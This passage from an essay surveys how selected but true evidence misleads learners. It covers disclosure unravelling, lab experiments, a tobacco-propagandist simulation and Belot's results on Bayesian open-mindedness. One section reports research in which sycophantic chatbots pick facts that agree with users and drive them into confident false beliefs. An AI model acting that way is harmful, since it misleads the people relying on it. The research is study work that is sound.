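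Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would pay the average, 3, for every product. This could not last:

1. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 can get more than 3 by proving it, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and pay 2.
2. A seller with quality 3 now gains by disclosing. Silence then means quality 1 or 2, and buyers pay 1.5.
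3. A seller with quality 2 now gains by disclosing too. Only quality 1 remains, and buyers pay 1 to anyone who stays silent.

Economists call this process unravelling. In any group of silent sellers whose products differ in quality, the best product is worth more than the group's average, so its seller gains by revealing its quality. The process stops only when every seller who is still silent has a product of the lowest quality. Buyers and sellers who understand this reasoning can reach that outcome immediately.

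Buyers here learn the quality of every product, although most sellers would prefer to hide it. Unlike the judge, they don't have to be told the policy, because they can work it out from the seller's interest if they know what that interest is. Suppose a homeowner disputing a tax valuation wants a low estimate, but the assessor believes the owner wants a high one. The assessor will take silence as proof of the lowest value, so an owner who knows this will always say nothing. With five equally likely values, the assessor would then be certain of a falsehood four times out of five.

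Buyers must also know that disclosure is free. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and proving it costs 0.1. If all sellers below some quality c stay silent, buyers pay c/2 for a silent seller's product. The seller at c is indifferent between silence and disclosure when c − 0.1 = c/2, which gives c = 0.2. So the bottom fifth of sellers stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart.

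### A seller who may have no evidence

Unravelling is also incomplete if the seller could have an innocent reason for silence, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, but the seller has evidence of it only half the time and cannot prove when it has none. A silent seller may then be hiding unfavourable evidence or may simply have no evidence.

Suppose sellers with evidence disclose it if quality is above a cut-off c and hide it otherwise. A seller is silent for lack of evidence with probability 1/2, and the average quality in that case is 1/2. A seller has evidence and hides it with probability c/2, and the average quality is then also c/2. The average quality of silent sellers' products, which is what buyers will pay for them, is therefore

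(½ × ½ + c/2 × c/2) / (½ + c/2) = (1 + c²) / (2(1 + c)).

A seller exactly at the cut-off must get the same price from silence as from disclosure, so this price must equal c. That gives

c² + 2c − 1 = 0, and so c = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

Sellers whose evidence shows a quality below 0.414 hide it. About 71 per cent of sellers are silent, and about 29 per cent of the silent ones are hiding evidence. Buyers pay 0.414 for every silent seller's product, which is right on average but may be far from the true quality of a particular product. A product of quality 0.9 whose seller has no evidence sells for the same price as one of quality 0.05 whose seller is hiding the evidence.

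Even a small chance that the seller has no evidence keeps some qualities hidden. If the seller has evidence with probability q, and s is the square root of 1 − q, the same calculation gives a cut-off of s/(1 + s). This is about 0.24 when q is 0.9 and 0.091 when q is 0.99. If a seller has ten independent chances to obtain evidence before a single sale, each with probability one half, the cut-off drops to 1/33. Each extra chance makes a seller's claim to have no evidence less believable, so buyers come closer to learning every quality.

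Buyers can be too trusting or too suspicious. If they treat silence as uninformative, they pay 0.5 for a silent seller's product. If half of sellers have evidence, those with quality below 0.5 hide it. Silent sellers' products are then worth about 0.417 on average, so buyers overpay by about 0.083. If buyers instead assume that every silent seller is hiding the worst, they value these products at 0. All sellers with evidence then disclose it, and those without evidence get nothing for products worth 0.5 on average.

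The price of 0.414 gives buyers some protection even if they are wrong about the seller's motives. The average quality of silent sellers' products is lowest when sellers hide every quality below that average and disclose the rest, which is what they do with a cut-off of 0.414. Any other way of hiding evidence, whatever the seller's motive, leaves the average higher. Buyers who pay 0.414 for a silent seller's product therefore never overpay on average, as long as they are right about the distribution of quality and how often sellers have evidence. They may still underestimate the product of an honest seller who is silent only when they have no evidence.

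### Whether people reason this way

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory. A sender privately learned a number and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who acted on whatever the sender revealed. The instructions describe 45 rounds, with secret numbers from 1 to 5. If the unravelling argument holds, senders should disclose every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

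Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked senders how they thought receivers would act. The senders' beliefs were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed numbers, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding seems to have been a sensible response to credulous receivers. If receivers guessed 2.5 whenever a sender disclosed nothing, a sender who wanted a high guess would benefit from hiding a 1 or a 2. If senders hid all their 1s and 2s, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, and receivers would keep overestimating them until they learned the results.

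*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a later experiment that builds on this one, suggests that when a sender decides whether to disclose each of several attributes, seeing those choices side by side may help the receiver work out why some attributes are missing.

In a game between two people, a receiver may go wrong by misjudging the sender's motives. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, avoided this problem by using a computer as the curator and explaining its rule to participants, who had to pass a test on it before starting. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely on every draw. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether their average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants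 then estimated the average of all six. Each participant did eight such tasks at the University of Bonn's laboratory and could earn up to €18 for accuracy, on top of a fee for attending.

In one task, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed high then saw three more numbers, 110, 150 and 110, while the computer left out two. The four visible numbers average 130. But the computer would have shown any number above 100, so each missing number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The correct estimate was therefore (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The 74 participants who saw only the four numbers estimated 119.4 on average. A control group of 38, who also saw a 70 in place of each missing number, estimated 109.8. Both groups had the same information, so the difference must come from how they handled the missing numbers.

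Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for a correct estimate, to 1, for an estimate that averages only the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, participants who faced selection scored between 0.4 and 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the statistical method. Their estimates would have earned €6.33 on average, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

Participants differed widely around these averages. In the main treatment and two variants of it, 60 per cent were best described as either allowing correctly for the missing numbers or ignoring them completely. Many participants were inconsistent, and only 53 per cent followed one rule in at least three of the eight tasks. Of those who did, 87 per cent followed one of these two rules.

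Several of Enke's results are evidence against the idea that people fail mainly because the correction is hard to calculate. Almost 80 per cent of participants gave the right answer when he asked them for the average of numbers known to be above 100, or known to be below it. In another treatment, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct and the best guess for each missing number was 100. Participants neglected the missing numbers about as much as before. Neglect increased when he made the visible numbers harder to average, even though every missing number was 70 in both versions.

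Enke concludes that many people do not think of the missing numbers at all. In another treatment, he added a hint that participants should also pay attention to the numbers the computer did not show. Median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Because some neglect remained, he accepts that part of the problem is difficulty with the reasoning itself.

The main effect also appeared in a new group of 75 participants, and in an earlier set of experiments with 15 draws instead of six. Feedback from six practice tasks, with the true average revealed after each, did not visibly reduce how much participants neglected the missing numbers. Jin and colleagues limited their finding to people without repeated feedback, so the two experiments may differ on this point, though six tasks give people much less chance to learn than 45 rounds. In the earlier experiments, Enke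 also showed participants the estimates of two others who had done the same task, and most participants kept their own estimates.

Selection can also mislead people who learn from each other, even when nobody intends to mislead them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where participants could learn from the outcomes of others' investments. If others invest only in projects that look promising, their results make projects in general seem better than they are. The neglect was less severe when participants' information was more correlated, and more severe when the other investors were more sophisticated. The second effect presumably arises because good investors avoid more of the bad projects, which leaves fewer failures for others to see.

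## Simulated learners shown true but selected evidence

Enke's participants saw only a few numbers before making an estimate. In a simulation, researchers can follow an agent that makes the same mistake over hundreds of observations. They can also program the agent to calculate without error, so that any mistake in its conclusions comes from the selection.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) used simulated agents to study a strategy of the US tobacco industry. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway had documented how the industry promoted independent research that suited it, and also funded research but published only the helpful results. In 1954, for example, its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable findings. Historical records alone can't easily show how much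 this strategy delayed regulation, because many people smoked and the industry also gave money to politicians. Researchers can run a simulation with and without the propagandist and keep everything else the same.

### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

In the model, scientists compare two actions, such as an old and a new treatment. They know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is better and succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but they know only that the probability is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. In each round, every scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it n times and shares the number of successes with the scientists they are linked to. Those who prefer A use A, which produces no new evidence about B. A run ends when every scientist prefers A or every scientist is more than 99 per cent sure that B is better.

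Policymakers do no research. They start with a probability between 0 and 0.5 that B is better and condition on the studies they receive from some of the scientists. No one invents or alters a result, but the propagandist sees all the studies and sends every policymaker only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the size of a study from 1 trial to 1,000, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs, excluding those (at most 10 per cent) in which the scientists settled on A. In many settings, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

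An example shows how true studies can do this. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the alternative hypothesis is 40 per cent, and each study has 10 trials. A study with s successes multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by

(0.6/0.4)ˢ × (0.4/0.6)¹⁰⁻ˢ = 1.5²ˢ⁻¹⁰.

An average study has six successes and favours the truth by 2.25 to 1. But about one study in six has four successes or fewer, and each of these favours the false hypothesis by at least 2.25 to 1. If a policymaker starts with even odds and sees 17 of these studies and no others, the odds for the false hypothesis are at least 2.25¹⁷, or about 970,000 to 1. They will typically be nearer 300 million to 1, because some of the studies have three successes or fewer. The propagandist needs about 102 studies to find 17 of these. An agent that saw all 102 would typically give odds of about 10³⁶ to 1 for the truth.

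The policymaker mistakenly treats the 17 studies as a random sample. Neither of the two hypotheses, combined with that assumption, describes what the propagandist sends, so this is another misspecified model of the kind Berk studied. The consistently low results are a warning sign, because if B's success rate were 40 per cent, 17 random studies would all have four successes or fewer only about once in 2,400 times. An agent that considers only the two success rates cannot use this clue.

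An agent that knew the propagandist's rule would draw the opposite conclusion from some of the same evidence. The probability that a study with at most four successes has exactly four is 67 per cent if B's success rate is 60 per cent, but only 40 per cent if the rate is 40 per cent. To this agent, a study with four successes therefore favours the truth by about 1.69 to 1. If all 17 studies had exactly four successes, the trusting policymaker would give odds of 970,000 to 1 for the falsehood, while the agent that knew the rule would give about 7,700 to 1 for the truth.

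### When the propagandist wins

Policymakers in the full model also hear directly from some scientists. Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war, and the balance can be measured in log odds. In the example above, each scientist a policymaker listens to adds an average of 0.81 nats per round in favour of the truth. Every scientist in the community, whether or not the policymaker listens to them, also gives the propagandist an average of 0.19 nats of misleading evidence. The policymaker therefore tends towards the truth only if they listen to more than 0.19/0.81, or about 24 per cent, of the scientists. With 20 scientists, that means listening to at least five.

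The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other settings:

| B's success rate | Trials per study | Share of scientists a policymaker must hear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 79% |
| 0.55 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 24% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3% |

In the simulations, too, policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and, in general, when studies were larger. A larger advantage and larger studies both lead to fewer misleading results. Hiring more scientists often made policymakers do worse if they still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more studies to choose from.

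Part of the propagandist's advantage comes from double counting, since a policymaker may receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist and count it twice. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, but they also ran the simulations without double counting and found similar patterns with a weaker propagandist. The difference can be large. With a success rate of 0.55 and 10 trials per study, the required share falls from 79 to 44 per cent if policymakers ignore duplicates.

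Kevin Zollman had earlier found that scientists who share results less widely can be less likely to settle on a false theory, because a few misleading results do not sway everyone at once. But they also take longer to reach consensus, which gives the propagandist more time. If the propagandist is swaying policymakers more than the scientists are, policymakers end up further from the truth the longer the scientists take.

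A propagandist can also run new studies and publish only those unfavourable to B. This works best when each study is as small as possible. Suppose B's success rate is 0.55 and the propagandist can run 50 trials in total. Fifty studies of one trial each produce on average 22.5 failures to publish, which add 4.5 nats in favour of the falsehood. Five studies of ten trials each add about 0.8 nats on average, and a single study of 50 trials adds about 0.2. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues argue that sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and policymakers have less reason to distrust independent research.

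A curator can slow learning without meaning to mislead anyone. In another version of the model, policymakers get all their information from a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study on each side in every round. Their beliefs were never more accurate than they would have been with two randomly chosen studies, and were often much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth, because studies that favour B are stronger on average than those that favour A. In the 60 per cent example, a balanced pair gives only about a quarter as much evidence for the truth as two random studies.

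Weatherall and colleagues think the model is realistic enough to show how such deception may work in practice, and they rely on the historical record for evidence that the industry used the strategy. The simulations support the claim that selection alone can produce the false belief. They don't show how often it does, because every policymaker in them accepts the propagandist's studies at face value. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real policymakers might spot a propagandist by comparing statistics across sources, or might change how they update their beliefs, but they leave both ideas to future work.

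### A chatbot that agrees with its user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) study a curator that is sycophantic, a chatbot that tends to agree with whatever its user says. Unlike the propagandist, who wants policymakers to believe one particular thing, the chatbot has no particular belief to promote. They were responding to a series of reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. An organisation called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases.

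The simulated user is unsure about a claim H, such as "vaccines are safe", which is in fact true. She starts with a probability of 1/2. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random according to her current probabilities. If she gives H a probability of 0.7, she affirms it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately collects two facts. Each supports H with probability 0.6. If H were false, each would support it with probability 0.4.
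3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it makes the sycophantic choice, the report that most strengthens the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user conditions on the report.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99 per cent sure that H was false, even if she later recovered.

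The first simulations paired a user who believed the bot was impartial with a bot that could invent facts. At π = 1, every report confirmed what the user had just said and carried no information about H, so about half of the users became certain of the falsehood. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented them to agree with the user, which suggests that agreement does harm beyond the harm done by false information.

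Chandra and colleagues then restricted the bot to true facts. A sycophantic bot now has to choose between the two facts it has. If the user says that H is true, it can support her unless both facts point the other way. This changes the probability that the reported fact supports H:

| User's stated opinion | Impartial choice | Sycophantic choice |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| H is false | 0.60 | 0.36 |

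The restriction reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them, and the rate was still significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so we can also calculate the probability that she would at some point become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood in an unlimited conversation. It is about 0.8 per cent if the bot is impartial, 6 per cent if half of its choices are sycophantic and 15 per cent if all of them are. The rates for 100 rounds must be somewhat lower.

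Whether she recovers depends on π. When she is nearly certain that H is false, she almost always says so, and the next fact supports H with probability 0.6 − 0.24π. If π is greater than about 0.42, this probability is below one half, so her false belief tends to sustain itself and she may never recover. At lower values of π, the facts tend to move her back toward H, and any spiral is temporary. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a follow-up to this work, also treats the user's opinion as a system with two stable states, one of them delusional.

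It is unclear whether real chatbots fall above or below 0.42. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50 to 70 per cent from a 2025 study by Aaron Fanous and others. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same study for a rate of 58.2 per cent on medical and mathematical questions, but add that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. None of these figures directly measures how often a chatbot picks the most agreeable of several true facts.

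The result also depends on the user saying what she believes. If she affirmed and denied H equally often whatever she believed, the two columns of the table would have the same average, 0.6, and the factual bot could not stop her from learning the truth.

### Agreement that looks like ordinary evidence

Batista and Griffiths analyse a slightly different chatbot, which produces each example as if the user's stated hypothesis were true. Since the user picks that hypothesis according to her current beliefs, she receives each possible example with the probability she expected. They prove that the average belief across users stays at its starting value, although individual users become more and more confident.

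If she is choosing among a few hypotheses that predict different data, she will almost surely become certain of one of them. The probability that she settles on the true one equals the probability she gave it at the start. A user who began by giving the truth a probability of 10 per cent will therefore become certain of a falsehood nine times in ten. Unlike the policymaker with 17 unfavourable studies, she gets no statistical warning that anything is wrong, because her data follow exactly the distribution her prior implies.

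Batista and Griffiths tested this idea on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They then told a chatbot their hypothesis, saw another sequence and revised their answer, giving three answers in all. In one group, the bot chose sequences that fitted both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule. Someone who suggested "increases by 2", for example, might see 8, 10, 12, which doesn't help them tell the true rule from their guess.

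In this group, 8.4 per cent discovered the rule, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Participants who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions on which sequences to show did no better, at 5.9 per cent. Batista and Griffiths report that this default bot also raised confidence by about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did. When the sequences were chosen to contradict the participant's hypothesis, 14.1 per cent discovered the rule, which was not significantly more than with confirming sequences. The evidence that random sequences helped more than the default bot is therefore much clearer than the evidence that contradicting participants helped more than agreeing with them.

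### A user who suspects sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports but not how often the bot is sycophantic (π). She starts with a uniform prior on π and learns about π and H together. If a bot often invents facts to please her, she usually notices that it agrees with her too much, discounts its reports and remains unsure about H. With this kind of bot, spirals were significantly more common than the baseline only for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upwards.

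When the bot was restricted to true facts, this user's rate was significantly above the baseline for π of 0.2 or more. The factual bot misled her more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the factual bot's sycophancy is harder to detect, and the probabilities support this. A sycophantic bot that can invent facts supports her stated opinion every time. A sycophantic bot restricted to true facts supports it 84 per cent of the time when she is right and 64 per cent when she is wrong, compared with 60 and 40 per cent for an impartial bot.

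These effects are much smaller than those for the trusting user. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the scale on the charts ends at 0.015 for suspicious users and at 0.6 for trusting users. Chandra and colleagues compare the suspicious user to the judge who knows the prosecutor's policy. A limit similar to the one on the judge's confident errors applies to this user, because she is right about how the bot works and unsure only of π. She starts by giving H a probability of 1/2, so if H is true, she can become 99 per cent sure that it is false in at most 1 conversation in 99, averaged over her prior on π. The rate can be higher for a particular value of π, but it can't be high for most values.

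Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase could affect many people if a billion use chatbots. But the large effects in their simulations, like those in the propagandist model, occur only when the agent is wrong about how the curator selects the evidence.

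## A sequence chosen to keep an open-minded agent changing its mind

The propagandist and the chatbot succeeded because the agent misunderstood how they chose the evidence. A curator who writes the whole sequence doesn't need the agent to make such a mistake. Belot describes a question about the digits of the sequence, all of which the agent sees, and shows how the curator can keep the agent from ever settling on an answer.

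The question is whether the sequence is eventually periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats one block of digits forever. An example is 0110 followed by endless repetitions of 10. We call the set of these sequences R; they are the binary expansions of the rational numbers. A finite opening and a finite block specify each member, so R is countable and we can list its members as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on.

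R is also dense, which means that every finite string of digits is the beginning of some sequence in R. Every finite string is also the beginning of some sequence outside R, so no finite amount of data can confirm or refute that the observed sequence is in R. After a million digits of perfect repetition, the pattern may still break, and a million patternless digits may be followed by 01 repeating forever. The complete sequence does determine whether it is in R, so R is an identifiable hypothesis, and every countably additive agent is certain that it will converge to the truth about R.

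Belot's standard for success is weaker than convergence. It requires the agent's probability for R to eventually stay at or above one half if the stream is in R, and below one half otherwise.

### Priors that keep the question open

An agent that treats the digits as flips of a fair coin gives each string of n digits probability 2⁻ⁿ. Each stream therefore has probability zero, and so does R, because R is countable. This agent is certain that the stream is outside R, and if the curator shows it a member of R, it stays certain and wrong forever. Another agent might give probability 9/10 to r₁, 9/100 to r₂, 9/1000 to r₃ and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so this agent is certain that the stream is in R, whatever it sees.

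Both agents have full support, meaning that they give positive probability to every finite string, but neither can learn anything about R. Belot therefore defines a stronger condition. A prior is open-minded about R if every finite string has one extension after which the agent's probability for R is at least one half and another after which it is below one half.

To construct such a prior, we can mix the two above in equal parts. The agent then starts with probability 1/2 for R. Each new digit halves the probability of the fair-coin part, while the other part loses the weight of every listed sequence that the digit contradicts. After n digits, the odds in favour of R are

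2ⁿ × (9/10ⁱ + 9/10ʲ + …),

where the sum runs over the positions i, j, … of the listed sequences that still fit the digits.

The odds rise if the digits follow one listed sequence, because its weight stays in the sum while 2ⁿ keeps doubling. They fall if each new digit rules out the first surviving sequence in the list. That sequence has at least nine times the combined weight of all later ones, so losing it cuts the sum to a tenth or less, and the odds fall by a factor of at least five even though 2ⁿ doubles. The digits can continue in either way after any string, so the prior is open-minded.

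### The curator's procedure

A curator who knows this prior can proceed as follows:

1. Find the first sequence in the list that fits the digits so far, and show its digits until the agent's probability for R passes one half.
2. Find the first surviving sequence again, and show the opposite of its next digit. Repeat this, digit by digit, until the probability falls below one half.
3. Go back to step 1.

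Suppose r₁ consists entirely of zeros. Seven zeros raise the odds for R to at least 115 to 1, so the agent is 99 per cent sure that the sequence is eventually periodic. Five contrary digits then bring the probability of R below 4 per cent. If the first sequence in the list that still fits is the twentieth, the curator can raise the probability above 90 per cent again by following that sequence until the agent has seen 67 digits in all.

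Each round eliminates at least one more sequence from the front of the list, so the finished stream is not in R. The right answer is therefore "no", but the agent leans towards "yes" infinitely often, which puts the stream in the failure set. The agent is sometimes very confident of "yes", but the next round always removes that confidence. Its probability never converges, so the agent does not end up confidently wrong, and the stream is not deceptive in Gong and colleagues' sense.

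The agent would have thought such a history very unlikely. It expects its probability for R to stay the same on average, so when that probability is 0.1, it gives at most a one in nine chance of ever reaching 0.9. The chance of falling back from 0.9 to 0.1 is also at most one in nine. Ten such swings in a row have a probability of at most 1 in 9¹⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion, and endless swings have probability zero. The curator can still produce ten swings with a finite number of digits, and can then continue producing more.

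### A game that measures the failure set

The streams that keep this agent changing its mind have probability zero under its prior, but in another sense there are a great many of them. Belot shows this with the Banach–Mazur game. Two players first choose a set A of streams. Player 1 then writes a finite string of digits of any length, Player 2 adds another, and they alternate forever. Player 1 wins if the resulting stream is in A, and otherwise Player 2 wins.

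Suppose A is the set of streams that never contain ten ones in a row. Player 2 wins on the first turn by writing ten ones. A is nowhere dense, meaning that every finite string can be extended to one that no stream in the set begins with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets N₁, N₂, N₃, …, and Player 2 can keep the stream out of it by using the first turn to rule out N₁, the second to rule out N₂ and so on. Stefan Banach proved the converse for the unit interval, that Player 2 has a winning strategy only if the set is meagre. John Oxtoby's more general version dates from 1957. Player 2 can therefore always keep the stream out of a set exactly when the set is meagre, and can always force the stream into the complement of such a set, which is called comeagre.

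Player 2 can make an open-minded agent change its mind endlessly. On each turn, Player 2 writes a string that brings the agent's probability for R to at least one half, and then one that brings it below one half. Both strings always exist, whatever Player 1 has just written, because the agent is open-minded. The failure set is therefore comeagre.

The result can also be proved directly, without Oxtoby's theorem. Let Nₖ be the set of streams on which the agent changes its mind fewer than k times. Any finite string can be extended to a longer finite string on which the agent changes its mind at least k times. No member of Nₖ begins with that longer string, so Nₖ is nowhere dense. The union of N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on is therefore meagre, and it consists of the streams on which the agent changes its mind only finitely often. It contains every stream on which the agent succeeds, and also every deceptive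 stream, since an agent whose probability converges to 0 or 1 changes its mind only finitely often.

By this standard, the open-minded agent does worse than the agent with the fair-coin prior, which fails only on R, a countable and therefore meagre set. The agent that is certain of R does worst, because it is certain of a falsehood on every stream outside R, and those streams form a comeagre set.

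The game also shows that a curator doesn't need to write the whole sequence. Player 1's turns could come from an honest source or from chance, as long as the curator gets infinitely many turns and can make each as long as necessary. A curator can even defeat countably many agents with one stream, because the intersection of countably many comeagre sets is comeagre. Player 2 unsettles one agent per turn and keeps returning to each.

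### The charge of arrogance

Belot objects that a Bayesian agent must be certain it will succeed at this problem. In his words, the theory "renders a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He does not blame the agent for failing, since the same argument works against any rule for guessing, Bayesian or not, that never commits irrevocably on finite data.

He imagines someone choosing a prior for this problem. Every prior they consider has an infinite failure set, which contains streams beginning with any given finite string, and every prior gives its own failure set probability zero. They therefore can't adopt a countably additive prior as their own opinion and also think that it might fail. Adjusting the prior doesn't solve the problem. If its failure set is countable, they can spread a tiny amount of probability over those streams so that the agent succeeds on all of them. But the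 new prior will fail on infinitely many streams that the old one could handle, and its failure set may even be comeagre where the old one was meagre.

Belot thinks the agent cannot dismiss the failure set as a collection of far-fetched sceptical scenarios. Such scenarios normally involve an error that no evidence would expose, but in this problem the data eventually refute every wrong hypothesis about which stream the agent is watching.

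He also considers a ban on open-minded priors. Suppose the digits record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. An astronomer thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic with a very complicated pattern. Chaotic motion can look periodic for long stretches. It would be strange for a ban to require the astronomer to accept that some finite record would settle the question, whatever came later.

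A related result applies to every prior, open-minded or not. An agent that forecasts each digit is "high-low calibrated" if its forecasts match the frequency of ones in the long run, both when it gives a one a probability of at least one half and when it gives a lower probability. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), proves that every forecaster fails to be high-low calibrated on a comeagre set of streams. Player 2 causes this failure by writing, on each turn, a one whenever the forecast is below one half and a zero otherwise.

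The agent with the flat prior on a coin's bias forecasts a one with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k ones in n digits. Against this agent, the rule for choosing digits produces 010101…, and the forecasts are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, …. The agent is right that half the digits are ones, but anyone who separates its higher forecasts from its lower ones will find that a zero follows every forecast of 1/2 and a one follows every lower forecast.

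### Whether topological size matters

On de Finetti's theory, an agent's probabilities only have to be coherent, so a set's topological size cannot by itself make any probability for it irrational. Huttegger (2015) develops an objection of this kind in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*. Because topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational degrees of belief, he sees no reason to expect a general principle that gives every comeagre set positive probability. Belot can answer that topological size at least does not depend on any agent's opinions, whereas the agent's certainty of success comes entirely from its own prior.

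Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that a principle linking probability to meagreness would require extreme opinions. They attribute two conditions to Belot: an agent should not give probability 1 to a meagre set of streams, and should give probability 0 to every meagre set. Ordinary statistical models break the first condition. For example, an agent that believes a coin is fair is certain that the frequency of ones will settle at one half, but the streams in which this happens form a meagre set.

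An agent that obeyed the second condition would also have to be certain, before seeing any data, that the frequency of ones will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. The streams that behave this way are comeagre, because Player 2 can add zeros until the frequency is almost 0 and then ones until it is almost 1, so all other streams together form a meagre set. No observation to which the agent gave positive probability could change its mind. Cisewski and colleagues call such a standard of modesty self-defeating.

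No countably additive prior can satisfy either condition. Take any countable dense set of streams that each have probability zero. Mark every stream that shares the first one's opening digits, using enough digits that the streams marked have total probability at most ε/2. Do the same for the second with ε/4, for the third with ε/8 and so on. The marked streams have total probability at most ε, but the unmarked streams form a nowhere dense set, because every finite string can be extended so that all streams beginning with the extension are marked. Repeat this for ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The streams marked every time form a comeagre set with probability zero.

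Belot knows this result, which he takes from Oxtoby, so it would be uncharitable to read him as demanding that every comeagre set have positive probability. He says one might have hoped that the comeagre sets an agent has to ignore would be obscure ones of no interest to a theory of knowledge, and he complains that they include the set of streams on which the agent fails at a simple question. Cisewski and colleagues refute a general principle that this complaint doesn't require. But without the principle, the fact that these streams form a comeagre set is a weaker reason for an agent to take them seriously, and Belot needs another. The possibility of a curator provides one. A winning strategy for Player 2 is a set of instructions for a curator, and an agent that suspects someone may be following them has grounds for doubt that don't depend on any link between topology and probability.

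Cisewski and colleagues propose to judge agents' modesty by whether they can resolve their disagreements. They rely on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two countably additive agents agree on which events have probability zero, both are certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero as they share evidence. An agent is more modest the more rivals it could come to agree with. Someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon is immodest, because only fellow pessimists could reach agreement with them. This is a reasonable standard for a scientific community when nobody chooses what it observes. It gives less protection against a curator, because the agents' certainty that they will agree also comes from their priors, and a single stream of evidence can keep a whole community of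 open-minded agents changing their minds.

### Whether an agent should be open-minded

Huttegger also questions whether open-mindedness is as attractive as it sounds. No agent can be open-minded about every set, because that would require giving every single stream positive probability, and only countably many streams can have positive probability. He cites Elga's result that an agent which is not open-minded about R will be certain of the answer after some finite string. For example, if after some string the agent's probability for R can never again fall below one half, the agent, being certain that this probability will converge to 0 or 1, must be certain that it will converge to 1. The agent is therefore already certain that the stream is in R.

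Huttegger gives an example in which such certainty is sensible. An agent believes that the digits are tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, and it gives positive probability to every rational bias from 0 to 1 and none to irrational ones. Once it has seen a zero and a one, possibly after only two digits, it knows that the coin can land both ways, so it permanently gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the sequence is eventually constant. This certainty is justified if a coin is producing the digits. But if a curator writes 01 and then ones forever, the sequence is eventually constant and the agent will never find out.

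The curator can therefore make any agent with full support fail on Belot's problem. If some string leaves the agent's probability for R stuck at 0 or 1, the curator can present that string and continue with a stream for which that answer is false, so the agent will be confidently wrong forever. If no string does this, the agent is open-minded and the curator can keep it changing its mind.

### The appeal to finite data

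Huttegger thinks Belot's argument loses most of its force because nobody observes an infinite sequence. If an agent has full support, its success set and its failure set are both dense, so no finite string determines which set the stream belongs to. He regards infinite sequences as idealisations of very long finite ones, and concludes that distinctions that would take infinitely many observations to draw should not count against the agent.

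To make this precise, he uses a construction that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1948. It has no individual streams, and it treats two sets as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. For example, if the agent gives the stream 110000… probability zero, the set of all streams that begin with 110 is the same with or without that stream. The failure set becomes identical to the empty set, so the agent converges to the truth without exception.

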